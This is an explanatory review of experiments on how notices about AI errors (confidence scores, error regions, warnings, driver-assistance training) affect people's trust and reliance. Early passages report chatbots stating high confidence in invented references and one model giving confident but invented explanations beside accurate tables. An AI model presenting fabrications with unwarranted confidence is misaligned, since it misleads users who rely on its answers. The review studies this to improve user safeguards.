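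Good calibration on one task doesn't guarantee it on another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) reports results from a quiz on reading charts and tables. GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 98% and was right 97% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stated 98% but was right only 84% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, stating 89% and getting 97% right. A user who switched between these products would have to learn what each one's scores meant. In the paper's harder test, models had to find answers in a folder of financial documents, and they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

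Models can be highly confident in their fabrications, as in the test on Saudi and European data protection law described earlier. Similarly, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident in *ConfidenceBench* about the wording of texts it did not remember. But Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on the same questions, so false recall need not come with high confidence. None of these tests measures how confident the newest models are when they invent a reference.

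### The case for scores

A confidence score can differ between real and invented citations, while a notice that a chatbot invents citations is the same beside every one. Even an imperfect score can save a lot of checking. In the worked example above, 20 of 100 answers were wrong. Suppose a score had an AUC of 0.78, like the internal confidence of the small GPT-4o model, and the user set a threshold that flagged 16 of the 20 wrong answers. Under the bell-curve model, it would also flag about 32 of the 80 right ones. The user could then check 48 answers instead of 100 and still find most of the errors, without knowing anything about the subject.

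Most of these experiments probably understate this benefit. In the studies of income, skin cancer, puzzles and city photographs, participants had to choose between the AI's answer and their own judgement, which was usually worse. Someone who doubts a chatbot's citation, however, can look it up. Kim and colleagues let participants check answers in this way, and theirs is the only one of these experiments on language models in which the AI's expressions of doubt improved people's final answers. But those expressions were random. The best test of a score would show users a reasonably accurate one and let them check the answers it flags, and that experiment is still missing. Behzad and colleagues compared scores with descriptions of error regions, but for a classifier.

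A single confidence score for a long answer would not show users which part to check. Sánchez describes a case in which Claude Fable 5, used at a company, combined accurate numerical tables with confident but invented explanations. A high score for the whole answer would have been too high for the explanations, and a low score would not have shown users which part to distrust. Separate scores for each claim could show this, but only if the model were actually less confident in the invented claims.

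## Experiments with automated aids and driver assistance

Psychologists were testing how people respond to learning how or why an automated aid errs long before language-model chatbots appeared. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma viewed slides of Fort Sill terrain and decided whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave its verdict. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, as the perfect automation schema would predict. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

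### How an explanation can excuse an error

Suppose the aid reports a soldier in a picture that shows only a bush. Students who know nothing about its weaknesses may decide that it is broken and ignore it from then on, while students who have heard that it sometimes mistakes shadows for people can treat the error as a special case. But this explanation doesn't tell them how often the aid will make that mistake, so it can make them as forgiving of a poor aid as of a good one.

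*Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009) describes a similar result from aviation. After an error, pilots who knew that an automated system was imperfect reduced their reliance on it less than pilots who did not know.

An explanation that only makes people more forgiving of an aid's errors makes them less cautious without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so it helps only if they have been rejecting a good aid. Telling users that a chatbot invents references because it predicts likely words might have the same effect. They would be less shocked by the next invented reference and might go on trusting the others. Adding a way to check references could prevent this, but Dzindolet and colleagues tested explanations of why errors occur, not instructions for finding them.

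### False alarms and misses

The aid in the soldier studies could report a soldier who wasn't there (a false alarm) or fail to report one who was (a miss). Designers can usually trade one error for the other by changing how much evidence an aid needs before it reports something.

False alarms give people a reason to doubt an aid's warnings, while misses make it less reasonable to assume that no warning means no danger. A driver who starts to change lanes and pulls back when a blind-spot warning sounds is complying with the warning. A driver who changes lanes without looking because no warning has sounded is trusting the system to detect any car that is there. Researchers in this field call only the second behaviour "reliance", which is narrower than the usual meaning.

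Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*, tested how error type affects trust, using a simulated farm vehicle that warned of obstacles. According to Mayer and colleagues, people whose system made only false alarms learned to trust its silence almost always and its alarms almost never. People whose system made only misses did the reverse. People also trusted the system less when its errors were recent. Other experiments have found a less symmetrical pattern. In one that Mayer and colleagues cite, misses made people doubt only the silence, while false alarms made them doubt both the alarms and the silence.

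Mayer and colleagues ran their own test for the tractor maker Deere & Company. They recruited 60 students and other young adults and 60 people aged about 70 to play the manager of a warehouse. Participants matched incoming packages to a list while an aid signalled when each truck was full. They could check a truck by holding down a key, but this hid the packages. The aid was correct for 90% of the trucks in the first hour and 60% in the last 20 minutes. It made only false alarms for half of the participants and only misses for the other half. The table shows how often participants acted on an alarm without checking.

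| Participants and type of error | First 20 minutes | Third 20 minutes | Last 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, false alarms | 47% | 35% | 34% |
| Younger, misses | 68% | 72% | 79% |
| Older, false alarms | 63% | 50% | 55% |
| Older, misses | 87% | 89% | 93% |

When the aid was silent, the type of error it made had no significant effect in either age group. Participants learned to doubt the aid's alarms when some proved false, but showed little sign of learning from its misses, even though they lost 200 points for each overloaded truck.

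This makes it less likely that users will learn a chatbot's errors from experience. An invented reference given without any sign of doubt is like a miss, since nothing prompts the reader to check it. Unlike the warehouse managers, a reader who accepts the reference may never find out that it was wrong.

### Reading about both kinds of error

Before the warehouse task began, Mayer and colleagues gave each participant one of three descriptions of the aid. The first said it was a well-proven product that would make no errors. The second said it was an untested prototype that would perform poorly. The third said it was very reliable but could make errors, and explained what misses and false alarms were. This third description is a precursor to notices that name error types.

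In the first 20 minutes, younger adults who had read about the proven product depended on the aid for 58% of trucks, compared with 41% for those who had read about the prototype and 35% for those who had read about the two kinds of error. Older adults who had read about the errors also depended on the aid less than those who had read about the proven product. Yet participants who had read about the errors expected the aid to perform about as well as the proven product. They seem to have checked it more without believing it was worse. Mayer and colleagues suggest that knowing the two kinds of error made people better at noticing and remembering them, so they underestimated the aid.

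The researchers conclude that telling new users about specific errors can reduce their dependence on a system too much. The scoring suggests that this was true for only one of the two aids. Participants gained 100 points for sending off a full truck and lost 200 for sending one too early, a difference of 300. With the aid that gave false alarms, about one alarm in ten was false, so checking every alarm saved participants about 30 points per truck on average. A younger adult would usually lose no more than 20 points by taking a quick look, because it would affect at most one package (losing 10 points instead of gaining 10). Checking was therefore worthwhile with this aid, but a waste of time with the other, whose alarms were all correct.

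A participant who knew which errors the aid made could have checked only where checking was useful. The description named both types of error without saying which one to expect, and its effect did not differ significantly between the two aids. Participants became more cautious, but there is no sign that they became more selective about when to check. A chatbot notice that lists every error language models can make, without saying which are common in that product, may well make users more cautious without making them more selective.

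The effect was also brief. From the second 20-minute block onwards, the differences between the three descriptions were no longer significant, while the effect of false alarms kept growing. Someone who uses a chatbot every day will soon have used it for far longer than the 20 minutes this effect lasted.

### Which figure to disclose

A description can also include how often each error happens. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 people searched sonar images of the seabed for mines, with an aid that drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. Half of the images contained a mine. The researchers used two settings of the aid, with the same overall accuracy but different mixes of errors. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the researchers' counts.

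| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Images without a mine that produced a false alarm | 12% | 24% |
| Images with a mine that the aid missed | 22% | 10% |
| Right overall | 83% | 83% |
| Chance that a boxed object was a mine | 87% | 79% |
| Chance that an image without a box had no mine | 80% | 88% |

One group learned the aid's false-alarm rate before each setting and the other did not. The informed group trusted the aid more, even though the information was about its errors. Their readiness to report a mine also stayed about the same under both settings, while the uninformed group reported mines more readily when the aid made more false alarms. But the informed group was no better at telling mines from other objects. The aid did not improve participants' accuracy, which was 84% in their second round without it and 81% and 82% with it.

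The false-alarm rate may have been the wrong figure to disclose. A person looking at a box needs to know the chance that it contains a mine, which is in the fourth row of the table. Working this out from the false-alarm rate also requires the miss rate and the share of images that contain mines. This chance can be very different outside the laboratory. If one image in a hundred contained a mine, a box under the setting with more false alarms would be right only about 4% of the time. The instructions also confused two rates by saying that 24% of "the trials" would have a false alarm. The 24% applied only to images without a mine, and the rate across all images was 12%.

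In an experiment, Du, Huang and Yang (2020) compared how different types of likelihood information affect trust, behaviour and performance. Their main conclusion is in the title, *Not All Information Is Equal*.

For a chatbot, the most useful figure is the error rate for the kind of output the reader is looking at. "28% of this model's references on binge eating disorder are invented" helps someone judge whether a reference on that topic is real. An error profile, such as "60% of this model's errors are invented references", is less useful for this because it could be true whether one reference in three or one in three hundred is invented.

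### Explaining how an aid works

Some researchers have described to users how an aid reaches its advice instead of how it fails. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had students steer a simulated ship past another one, with advice from an aid that was right in 28 of the 32 cases where the ship had to turn. The students learned beforehand that the aid considered safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation at sea. They followed its advice more often and steered more safely than students in an earlier experiment, who had followed a similar aid 71% of the time. In a second experiment, half of the participants also saw the aid's confidence in each piece of advice, but this did not help them.

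This appears to favour a fixed explanation over a confidence score, but the first comparison is weak. The researchers compared students from two separate experiments that used different aids as well as different instructions. The earlier aid ignored the navigation rules, and students often rejected its advice when it broke them. The new aid took the rules into account, so students may simply have found its advice more acceptable. The confidence result is stronger because it comes from comparing groups within one experiment.

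*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports the same contrast for people managing unmanned vehicles. Showing the aid's confidence did not help people use its advice more accurately or decide faster. The paper notes that graded warnings had helped in earlier experiments where people had a second task, perhaps because they had less time to verify the advice. Neither paper tested a description of an aid's errors, but both suggest that people can use general information about an aid when its confidence in each decision adds nothing.

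### Teaching drivers a system's limits

Driver assistance is a long-running test of teaching ordinary people where a product fails. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, and lane-keeping assist steers it within its lane. Used together, they are classed as Level 2 automation. The driver must watch the road throughout, because the system can fail in fog, on sharp bends or when approaching a stationary car.

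Carmakers list such limits in owners' manuals, but not in a form that is easy to learn. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, reviewed the manuals of 12 carmakers and found that the manuals used different names for the same systems and gave limited guidance on when not to rely on them. Dealers have little time to explain the limits. In one industry survey, handing over a new car took about 30 minutes in total.

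In 2013, Beggiato and Krems gave 51 drivers a correct, incomplete or incorrect description of adaptive cruise control before they used it in a simulator. With experience, the drivers' understanding moved closer to how the system really behaved, whichever description they had read. But unexpected failures damaged trust more than failures drivers knew about beforehand. Dzindolet and colleagues similarly found that an error does less harm to trust if people have been told to expect it. In later research by Beggiato and colleagues, drivers tended to forget limits they never encountered. This is a serious problem for teaching people about rare failures, which they are least likely to discover safely for themselves.

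The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, compared 39 drivers who had a strong mental model of adaptive cruise control with 39 who had a weak one. In a simulator, the drivers who understood the system better generally responded faster when it met a situation it could not handle. The study does not show which lessons give drivers a strong mental model.

DeGuzman and Donmez compared two kinds of training for drivers using driver assistance. Limitation-focused training teaches drivers the situations in which the system may fail. Responsibility-focused training teaches them what they must still do whatever the system is doing, such as watching the road and being ready to take over. Only the responsibility-focused training improved how drivers behaved in the simulator, which suggests that learning when the system may fail helped them less than learning what they must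 always do.

A Japanese experiment in 2026 compared limitation-focused training with capability-focused training, which explains how the system works, for example where its cameras are and why rain affects them. The researchers gave 55 drivers with no experience of Level 2 automation one of three short briefings. The basic one said only that the driver must monitor the road and take over when an alert sounded. After 15 minutes of automated driving in a simulator at about 80 km/h, the car ahead braked too hard for the system to cope, and the system alerted the driver to take over.

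| Briefing | Median time to take over | Trust before briefing (out of 100) | Trust after the drive | Time spent thinking about other things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2.7 seconds | 59 | 68 | 28% |
| Capability-focused | 2.1 seconds | 51 | 64 | 29% |
| Limitation-focused | 2.8 seconds | 52 | 72 | 39% |

Drivers who had learned how the system worked took over significantly faster than those who had learned its limits. At the speed used in the experiment, a car travels about 14 metres in the difference between the two groups' median times. But the first group was not significantly faster than drivers who had received only the basic briefing, so the experiment doesn't show that the explanation helped more than the briefing alone. The researchers also made a small error, reporting 21 reaction times for the 20 drivers who had learned the system's limits.

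Trust rose in all three groups, and the briefings made no significant difference to it. The limitation-focused group reported the most mind-wandering, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues' own driving experiment was more favourable to teaching drivers the systems' limits. They divided 36 middle-aged and older drivers into three groups of 12. One group read extracts from owners' manuals, one read a short illustrated summary on a tablet, and one practised in a simulator. The researchers prepared eight situations in which the systems could fail, including a motorcycle ahead, a hard-braking car, a lane closed by traffic cones and faded lane markings. The drivers took a quiz before training, straight afterwards, and again after driving a real car for about 37 minutes within the following week.

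All three groups learned a lot. Drivers who read the manuals scored 49 percentage points higher on the multiple-choice questions straight after training than before it, and still scored 46 points higher after the drive. Those who read the illustrated summary gained 18 points more than the manual readers straight after training, but after the drive this advantage was 14 points and no longer statistically significant. The summary gave no significant advantage on true-or-false questions at either time. Drivers who had read it also switched on lane-keeping assist 1.4 times as often as those who had read the manuals, and adaptive cruise control 1.45 times as often. The summary did not differ significantly from simulator practice on any of these measures.

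Zhang and colleagues describe this as safer engagement, but switching a system on more often isn't necessarily safer. Drivers may have kept switching it off when conditions became unsuitable, or they may just have felt more comfortable using it. The experiment didn't time an emergency takeover, so it can't show whether these drivers would have coped better with a failure.

### Why the driving studies disagree

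The Japanese and American results conflict less than they appear to. The American experiment mainly compared ways of presenting limits. The manuals and the summary both covered what the systems could and could not do, but the summary was shorter and had pictures. The Japanese experiment kept the length and format the same and changed the emphasis. So a short summary can be better than a manual even if explaining how a system works is better than listing its limits.

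They also measured different things. A quiz tests whether drivers remember that cruise control may not detect a motorcycle, while a takeover tests whether they notice an alert and brake. A driver with about two seconds to respond has no time to recall a list of limits and doesn't need to know why a takeover is needed. The capability-focused group had looked at the car's display more when another car cut in earlier in the drive, so they may have been quicker to notice or understand the alert.

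The number and choice of limits probably mattered as well. The Japanese limitation-focused briefing concentrated on poor visibility, when rain or fog affects the sensors, but the drive took place in stable conditions and the failure came from a car braking hard. The researchers suggest that drivers who had learned to expect trouble in fog may have relaxed on a clear road. The American training covered eight situations, including hard braking. A lesson on limits is unlikely to help with a failure it leaves out, and it might make that failure more surprising.

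All of these results are uncertain because the groups were small. One experiment had 12 drivers per group and the other had 15 to 20, so each could easily have missed a real difference. The Japanese researchers also didn't test whether drivers had learned what the briefings taught. The two main briefings overlapped a good deal, since even the one focused on capabilities mentioned that bad weather could delay alerts.

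Accurate information about a system's capabilities can also make drivers overconfident. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Singer and colleagues in which training had this effect when it emphasised what a system could do rather than its limits. The Japanese briefing explained both what the system could do and what could impair it, which may be why it did not raise trust more than the others.

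### From the road to a chatbot's answer

A driver can protect against fog, faded markings and a braking car in the same way, by watching the road and being ready to act. Knowing which failure is likely adds little, which would explain why responsibility-focused training worked and limitation-focused training did not. No single habit protects someone reading a chatbot's answer, because different error types need different checks. A reader who is told only to take responsibility would have to make every check or guess which one to make. Naming error types should therefore help chatbot users more than naming limits has helped drivers, though no experiment has compared the two.

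Readers also have more time than drivers. They can usually spend a minute looking something up before using it, so a fact about the system that takes too long to recall in an emergency can still help them. The quiz results are more relevant here than the takeover times, because they show that people can learn several specific limits from a short text and remember most of them for up to a week. They don't show that people will use what they know. Zhang and colleagues cite another study comparing manuals with multimedia training, in which knowledge improved a little and behaviour hardly changed.

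The driving evidence is too optimistic in one respect, because the Japanese simulator signalled its failure with a sound and a message. The briefings only had to prepare drivers for that moment. A chatbot usually gives no warning when it invents a reference, so the user has to decide to check while everything looks normal. The warehouse managers had to do the same when their aid was silent, and they were poor at learning when to check.

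Drivers had to remember a briefing from minutes or days earlier, and they gradually forgot the limits they never encountered. A chatbot could instead show a notice when it is needed, such as "This reference may not exist. Search for the title" directly below a reference. Readers would not have to remember the warning, and it would tell them what to do, as the responsibility-focused training did. They could still get used to the message and stop checking. In the Japanese experiment, drivers' average trust rose from 54 to 68 out of 100 over a session with only 15 minutes of automated driving, and drivers whose trust rose more tended to report more mind-wandering.

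## Experiments that tell people where a classifier fails

Researchers have used classifiers, not chatbots, to test notices that appear beside the cases where people need them. Classifiers' answers are easier to score because each one comes from a short list and the researchers know which are wrong. But the results apply only partly to chatbots, which can make kinds of errors that classifiers can't, such as inventing a court case.

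### Notices beside the weak cases

Cabrera and colleagues had 225 online workers each do one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. On each task, a third of the people worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers plus "behavior descriptions", short notes on how the AI performs on a particular kind of item. Each person judged 30 items. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only 2 of 5 items in one group and 1 of 5 in another. The descriptions appeared only beside the items in those two groups.

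| Task | Weak groups | Content of the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | How often the AI is right about such reviews |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | How often the AI confuses the two |
| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens; red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers | How often the AI confuses the two |

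All of these notices describe error regions. The notices for the image tasks also come close to naming an error type, because they describe the mistake itself. Someone who reads that the AI often confuses two kinds of woodpecker knows that its answer is doubtful and also what the right answer probably is.

On reviews and birds, people who had the AI and the notices were significantly more accurate than people working alone, by about 14 and 8 percentage points respectively. But they were not significantly more accurate overall on any task than people who saw the AI's answers without notices, and only this comparison isolates the effect of the notices. Each group had only about 25 people, so a difference of less than about 8 points would not have reached significance. On satellite images, people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, and no group did significantly better than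 another.

The notice helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People working alone could tell the two species apart fairly well, but those who saw the AI's answers without a notice often accepted its mistakes and did significantly worse. People who also saw the notice did about as well as those working alone, because they already knew enough to correct the AI once they had a reason to doubt it.

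The notices on fake reviews did not improve accuracy on the weak items. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. But there were only two possible answers, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Reversing the AI's answer wherever a notice appeared and following it everywhere else would have got 26 of 30 reviews right, or 87%. Participants with notices averaged about 70%, slightly below the 73% they would have got by always following the AI. People apparently did not work out what to do from an accuracy figure alone, and a notice saying "This answer is usually wrong, so choose the other one" might have worked better.

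People may also have needed time to learn how to use the notices. In an exploratory analysis, accuracy among those with notices rose by about 18 percentage points over the 30 reviews and 9 over the 30 birds, while the other groups showed no significant improvement. On reviews, the two groups with the AI started at a similar level and differed only later. Participants may have been confused because they had read that the AI was 90% accurate overall, but if the notices were correct, it could have got at most 23 of these 30 items right (77%).

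### More trust where there is no notice

Much of the apparent benefit came from items without a notice. On ordinary reviews, the AI's answers raised accuracy by about 14 points over working alone, and by about 21 points when notices accompanied the weak reviews. This seven-point difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the corresponding difference on birds. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that people relied more on the AI elsewhere once they knew where it failed. That is plausible, since students in the soldier studies also relied more on an aid when they knew why it might err, but people with notices did not report trusting the AI more or finding it more helpful.

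Relying more on the AI helps only where it is more accurate than the person. In this experiment it was right on 95% of the unmarked items, so following it on those was a good policy. The researchers could guarantee this accuracy because they had planted the errors themselves, but a real developer might miss a weak group. If the notices had covered the group with 2 right answers in 5 and missed the one with 1 in 5, the AI would have been right on 20 of the 25 unmarked items, or 80%. People working alone on the reviews were right only 56% of the time, so relying on the AI would still usually help them. But people working alone on satellite images did better than 80%, so extra trust would have made them less accurate. Even on the reviews, people who trusted the AI on the missed group would have been wrong four times out of five.

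Developers therefore need to search thoroughly for weak groups before publishing notices. Alternatively, they could teach users with examples. Cabrera and colleagues describe a method from Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag that finds clusters of similar cases around a classifier's failures and uses them to help people test their own idea of when to defer to it. This could cover weak spots that no developer has described. But people would have to remember the examples and recognise similar cases later, whereas Cabrera and colleagues' notices appeared beside each relevant item.

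### Accuracy on similar cases against a confidence score

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly comparing an error region with a confidence score. Its 272 participants saw facts about Californians, such as age, education and weekly working hours, and predicted whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. After 10 practice cases, they made 40 predictions for a bonus, learning after each one whether they had been right. All but one group also saw the predictions of an AI that was right on 32 of the 40 cases.

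To find where the AI was weak, the researchers trained a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict when the AI would be wrong. Their best tree had 517 nodes and was right only 66% of the time. They expected the full tree to overwhelm people, so they used its branches to group similar cases and showed a single accuracy figure for each group. A participant might read that the AI was 80% accurate overall and 82.5% accurate for similar individuals.

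| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI, and they got just one or two more cases right out of 40. Always following the AI would have scored 80%. The researchers recruited the group without the AI separately, so that comparison is less reliable than those among the other four groups. The one-point gap between the confidence score and accuracy on similar cases means little, because the reported standard errors suggest that the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 4 points in favour of the confidence score to 2 points against it.

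How often people followed the AI is more informative than the scores. The next table compares each group's odds of following the AI with those of people who saw only its predictions. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

| | Overall accuracy | Confidence score | Accuracy on similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| AI was wrong, and the figure for the case was below 80% | 1.4 (not significant) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
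| AI was wrong, and the figure for the case was above 80% | 1.3 (not significant) | 2.8 | 1.9 |

Telling people the AI's overall accuracy seems to have made them less cautious but no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, since they followed both more often by about the same factor. Showing the confidence score or the accuracy on similar cases did help them distinguish the two. They followed the AI more when it was right and, on average, no more when it was wrong, because they accepted fewer errors when the figure shown was low and more when it was high.

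Behzad and colleagues suggest that showing people the AI's accuracy on similar cases made their trust slightly better calibrated, mainly because they were less often misled by high figures. This is only a possibility, because the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant when the AI was wrong, whether the figure was high or low.

The design also made it hard for either message to outperform the other. The researchers chose cases in which both figures were above 80% or both were below it, so the two gave nearly the same information. They also chose the AI's eight errors so that four had misleadingly high figures. Someone relying only on either figure could therefore have spotted at most half of the errors. With an ordinary sample of cases, one message might have worked better than the other.

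More importantly, participants never learned what the "similar individuals" had in common. They saw the error region only as a number, which works much like a second confidence score. Someone who reads "65% accurate for similar individuals" can't tell whether the problem is age, occupation or working hours, so they can't recognise the next weak case or decide what to examine more closely. A notice such as "often wrong about self-employed people" would tell them which cases to check. The experiment shows that an error region given as a number works about as well as a confidence score, but it doesn't test whether describing the region or naming an error type would work better.

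Showing overall accuracy may still help people choose between products. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants could delegate each decision to any of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Showing each system's accuracy helped people avoid the poor ones but did not change how often they delegated. Even with full information about quality, participants delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

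### General warnings

A general warning gives people a reason to be careful but doesn't indicate where errors are likely. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested such warnings using an invented disease. Participants diagnosed it by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue samples. For the first 60 samples, an AI labelled each one as positive or negative. It was always wrong about the ten samples with one mix of colours, such as 40% dark and 60% light, and right about all the others. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

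In the first experiment, 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or neither. In the other two, some of the participants recruited online read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased, and the rest read no such warning. The third experiment also had a group who worked without the AI throughout. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of sample on which the AI was always wrong.

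| Experiment and message | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2: General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: General warning, no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that developers should emphasise the error rate more than the accuracy, but their data support this only weakly. The "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the group given no figure, but only in the second half of the AI phase. The difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was far from significant (p = 0.997 in that half). The averages differ in the direction the researchers expected, but the experiment doesn't show that either wording is better.

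The "80% correct" wording did not make the AI seem more accurate. Afterwards, that group estimated that 35% of the AI's recommendations had been wrong, while the "20% wrong" group estimated 27%. The group given no figure estimated 22%, which was closest to the actual 17%, but it followed the wrong recommendations most often.

The general warning worked in the second experiment, but when the researchers repeated the test in the third, it had no significant effect while the AI was on. They argue that it still protected people after the AI was turned off, because the warned group then no longer differed significantly from people who had never used the AI, while the unwarned group did. But this does not show that the warned and unwarned groups differed from each other, and a direct comparison found no significant difference. The warning probably has some effect, but it is not dependable.

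The experiments also compared an AI that wrongly diagnosed healthy patients (false positives) with one that missed sick patients (false negatives). The researchers expected people to resist false negatives more, since missing a disease seems worse. In the first experiment, people did follow the false positives more often, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. In the two later experiments that were designed to test it, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.27 and 0.06). The researchers did not tell participants which kind of error their AI made, so these results concern how people react to an error type they encounter, not whether naming it helps. The warehouse experiment described earlier did not test that either. A notice such as "this AI sometimes misses the disease" might have led participants to look harder at samples labelled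 negative.

### When caution has nothing to work with

The warnings about tissue samples barely reduced accuracy on the samples where the AI was right. In the first experiment, participants in every group judged 98% to 99% of those samples correctly. The task was easy enough for anyone who looked carefully, as the 4% error rate of people without the AI also suggests, so a warning only had to make people look for themselves.

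Caution is less useful on a hard task. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, asked 131 people to sort abstract shapes into two types by rules they had to work out, or to tell real photographs from AI-generated images. On their own, participants did moderately well, equivalent to about 68% accuracy for someone with no preference for either answer. In a later session, they judged 216 items with advice from a scripted AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then its accuracy fell in steps to 45% before recovering.

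Before that session, one group read that the AI was very good at the task despite occasional errors, and that they should use it. The other group also read that some errors could be obvious to people, that intuition was a useful guide to the others, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

| | Neutral instruction | Instruction to be sceptical |
|---|---|---|
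| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 46.0% | 44.2% |
| d′, calculated from these two rates | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Improvement over working alone | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The last row shows how much the AI's advice improved people's ability to tell the two categories apart, also measured as d′. The paper's abstract describes the sceptical instruction as making performance worse, but the overall difference is tiny and could easily be due to chance. The discussion section more accurately reports no change, with a slight tendency towards worse performance. Peters and Scharlau found that people who read the sceptical instruction benefited less from correct advice and were not clearly better protected from incorrect advice. The instruction improved results in only one of the four versions of the experiment.

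Participants noticed when the advice got worse, since their reported trust fell and did not recover. Yet when the advice improved again, they performed as well with it as at the start. As with the error estimates in the tissue experiment, people's opinion of the AI was only loosely connected to how they used it.

The difference in difficulty probably explains much of the contrast between the two papers. Someone who doubts a tissue label can look at the cells again, but someone who doubts the verdict on a realistic face has no better source to consult. In the decision model described earlier, a warning helps only if it leads to a check that can catch the error. An invented citation is like the tissue samples because the user can look it up, while a subtle legal inference is more like the faces because it is harder to check.

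*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested whether practice at finding an AI's errors makes people better at it. In the study, 234 people judged hotel reviews with an AI that highlighted the words behind each of its verdicts. Before or between the main tasks, some participants worked through eight practice reviews, in which they corrected the highlights and decided whether the AI was right. They then saw the correct answers.

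The training made people rely less on the AI but did not make their reliance more appropriate or improve their estimates of its accuracy. Participants who saw its weaknesses early underestimated it. The choice of examples may have caused this, because the AI was wrong on half of the practice reviews but on only 20% of the main ones. The researchers also picked the practice reviews to show that both the advice and the highlights could be misleading, not to teach a particular error region, so participants had little chance to learn where the AI made mistakes.

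### Explaining why the AI is uncertain

A notice can instead explain why a prediction may be wrong. *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) compared two causes of error in an experiment in which 240 people predicted health insurance costs with an AI's help. One cause was randomness in the data, since two people with the same age and health record can have very different medical bills. The other was a gap in what the AI had learned, which might occur if its training data included few similar patients.

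Both explanations made people rely less on the AI than when they saw no information about uncertainty, and the explanation about random data had the larger effect. Both also modestly increased people's satisfaction with the system and how useful they found it.

This is arguably the wrong way round. If costs vary at random, the user can't predict them any better than the AI and gains little by rejecting its estimate. If the AI has seen too few similar patients, a user who knows more about such patients might well improve on its estimate. People may have taken "random" to mean that the prediction was worthless, when it meant that nobody could predict much better. Whether relying on the AI less was a mistake depends on how good participants' own estimates were, which the fall in reliance alone doesn't show.

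The equivalent for a chatbot would be to tell users that its training text contained little about a subject. An expert might then use their own knowledge, but the explanation would help other users less.

### When errors in one task affect trust in another

Naming a product's errors could also affect how people use it for other tasks. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this with 611 people who played farmers predicting how much water two crops needed. Participants were told which weather measurements mattered most for the easy crop, but had to work this out themselves for the hard one. They reviewed the AI's errors for each crop over 20 past rounds, then practised for 10 more. In each of the 10 paid rounds, they could hand the prediction for either crop to the AI.

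For some participants, the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops. For others, it made large errors on one crop but still made the best possible predictions for the other. The errors on one crop should not have affected whether people used the AI for the crop it predicted well. The researchers ran the experiment with two kinds of unpredictable variation in the crops' needs.

| Crop the AI predicted well | Random variation | Delegated when the AI was good at both | Delegated when it was poor at the other crop |
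|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small, every round | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large, about one round in five | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Small, every round | 78% | 73% (not significant) |
| Hard | Large, about one round in five | 71% | 82% |

When the AI was poor at the hard crop, people used it less for the easy one. This cost them money, because the AI's average error on the easy crop was about 3 units of water or less, while their own was between 8 and 9. In one version, however, errors on the easy crop made people use the AI more for the hard one, which Erlei and colleagues had not expected. These participants trusted the AI less in general but had more confidence in its predictions for the hard crop, so perhaps the contrast made its strength there easier to notice.

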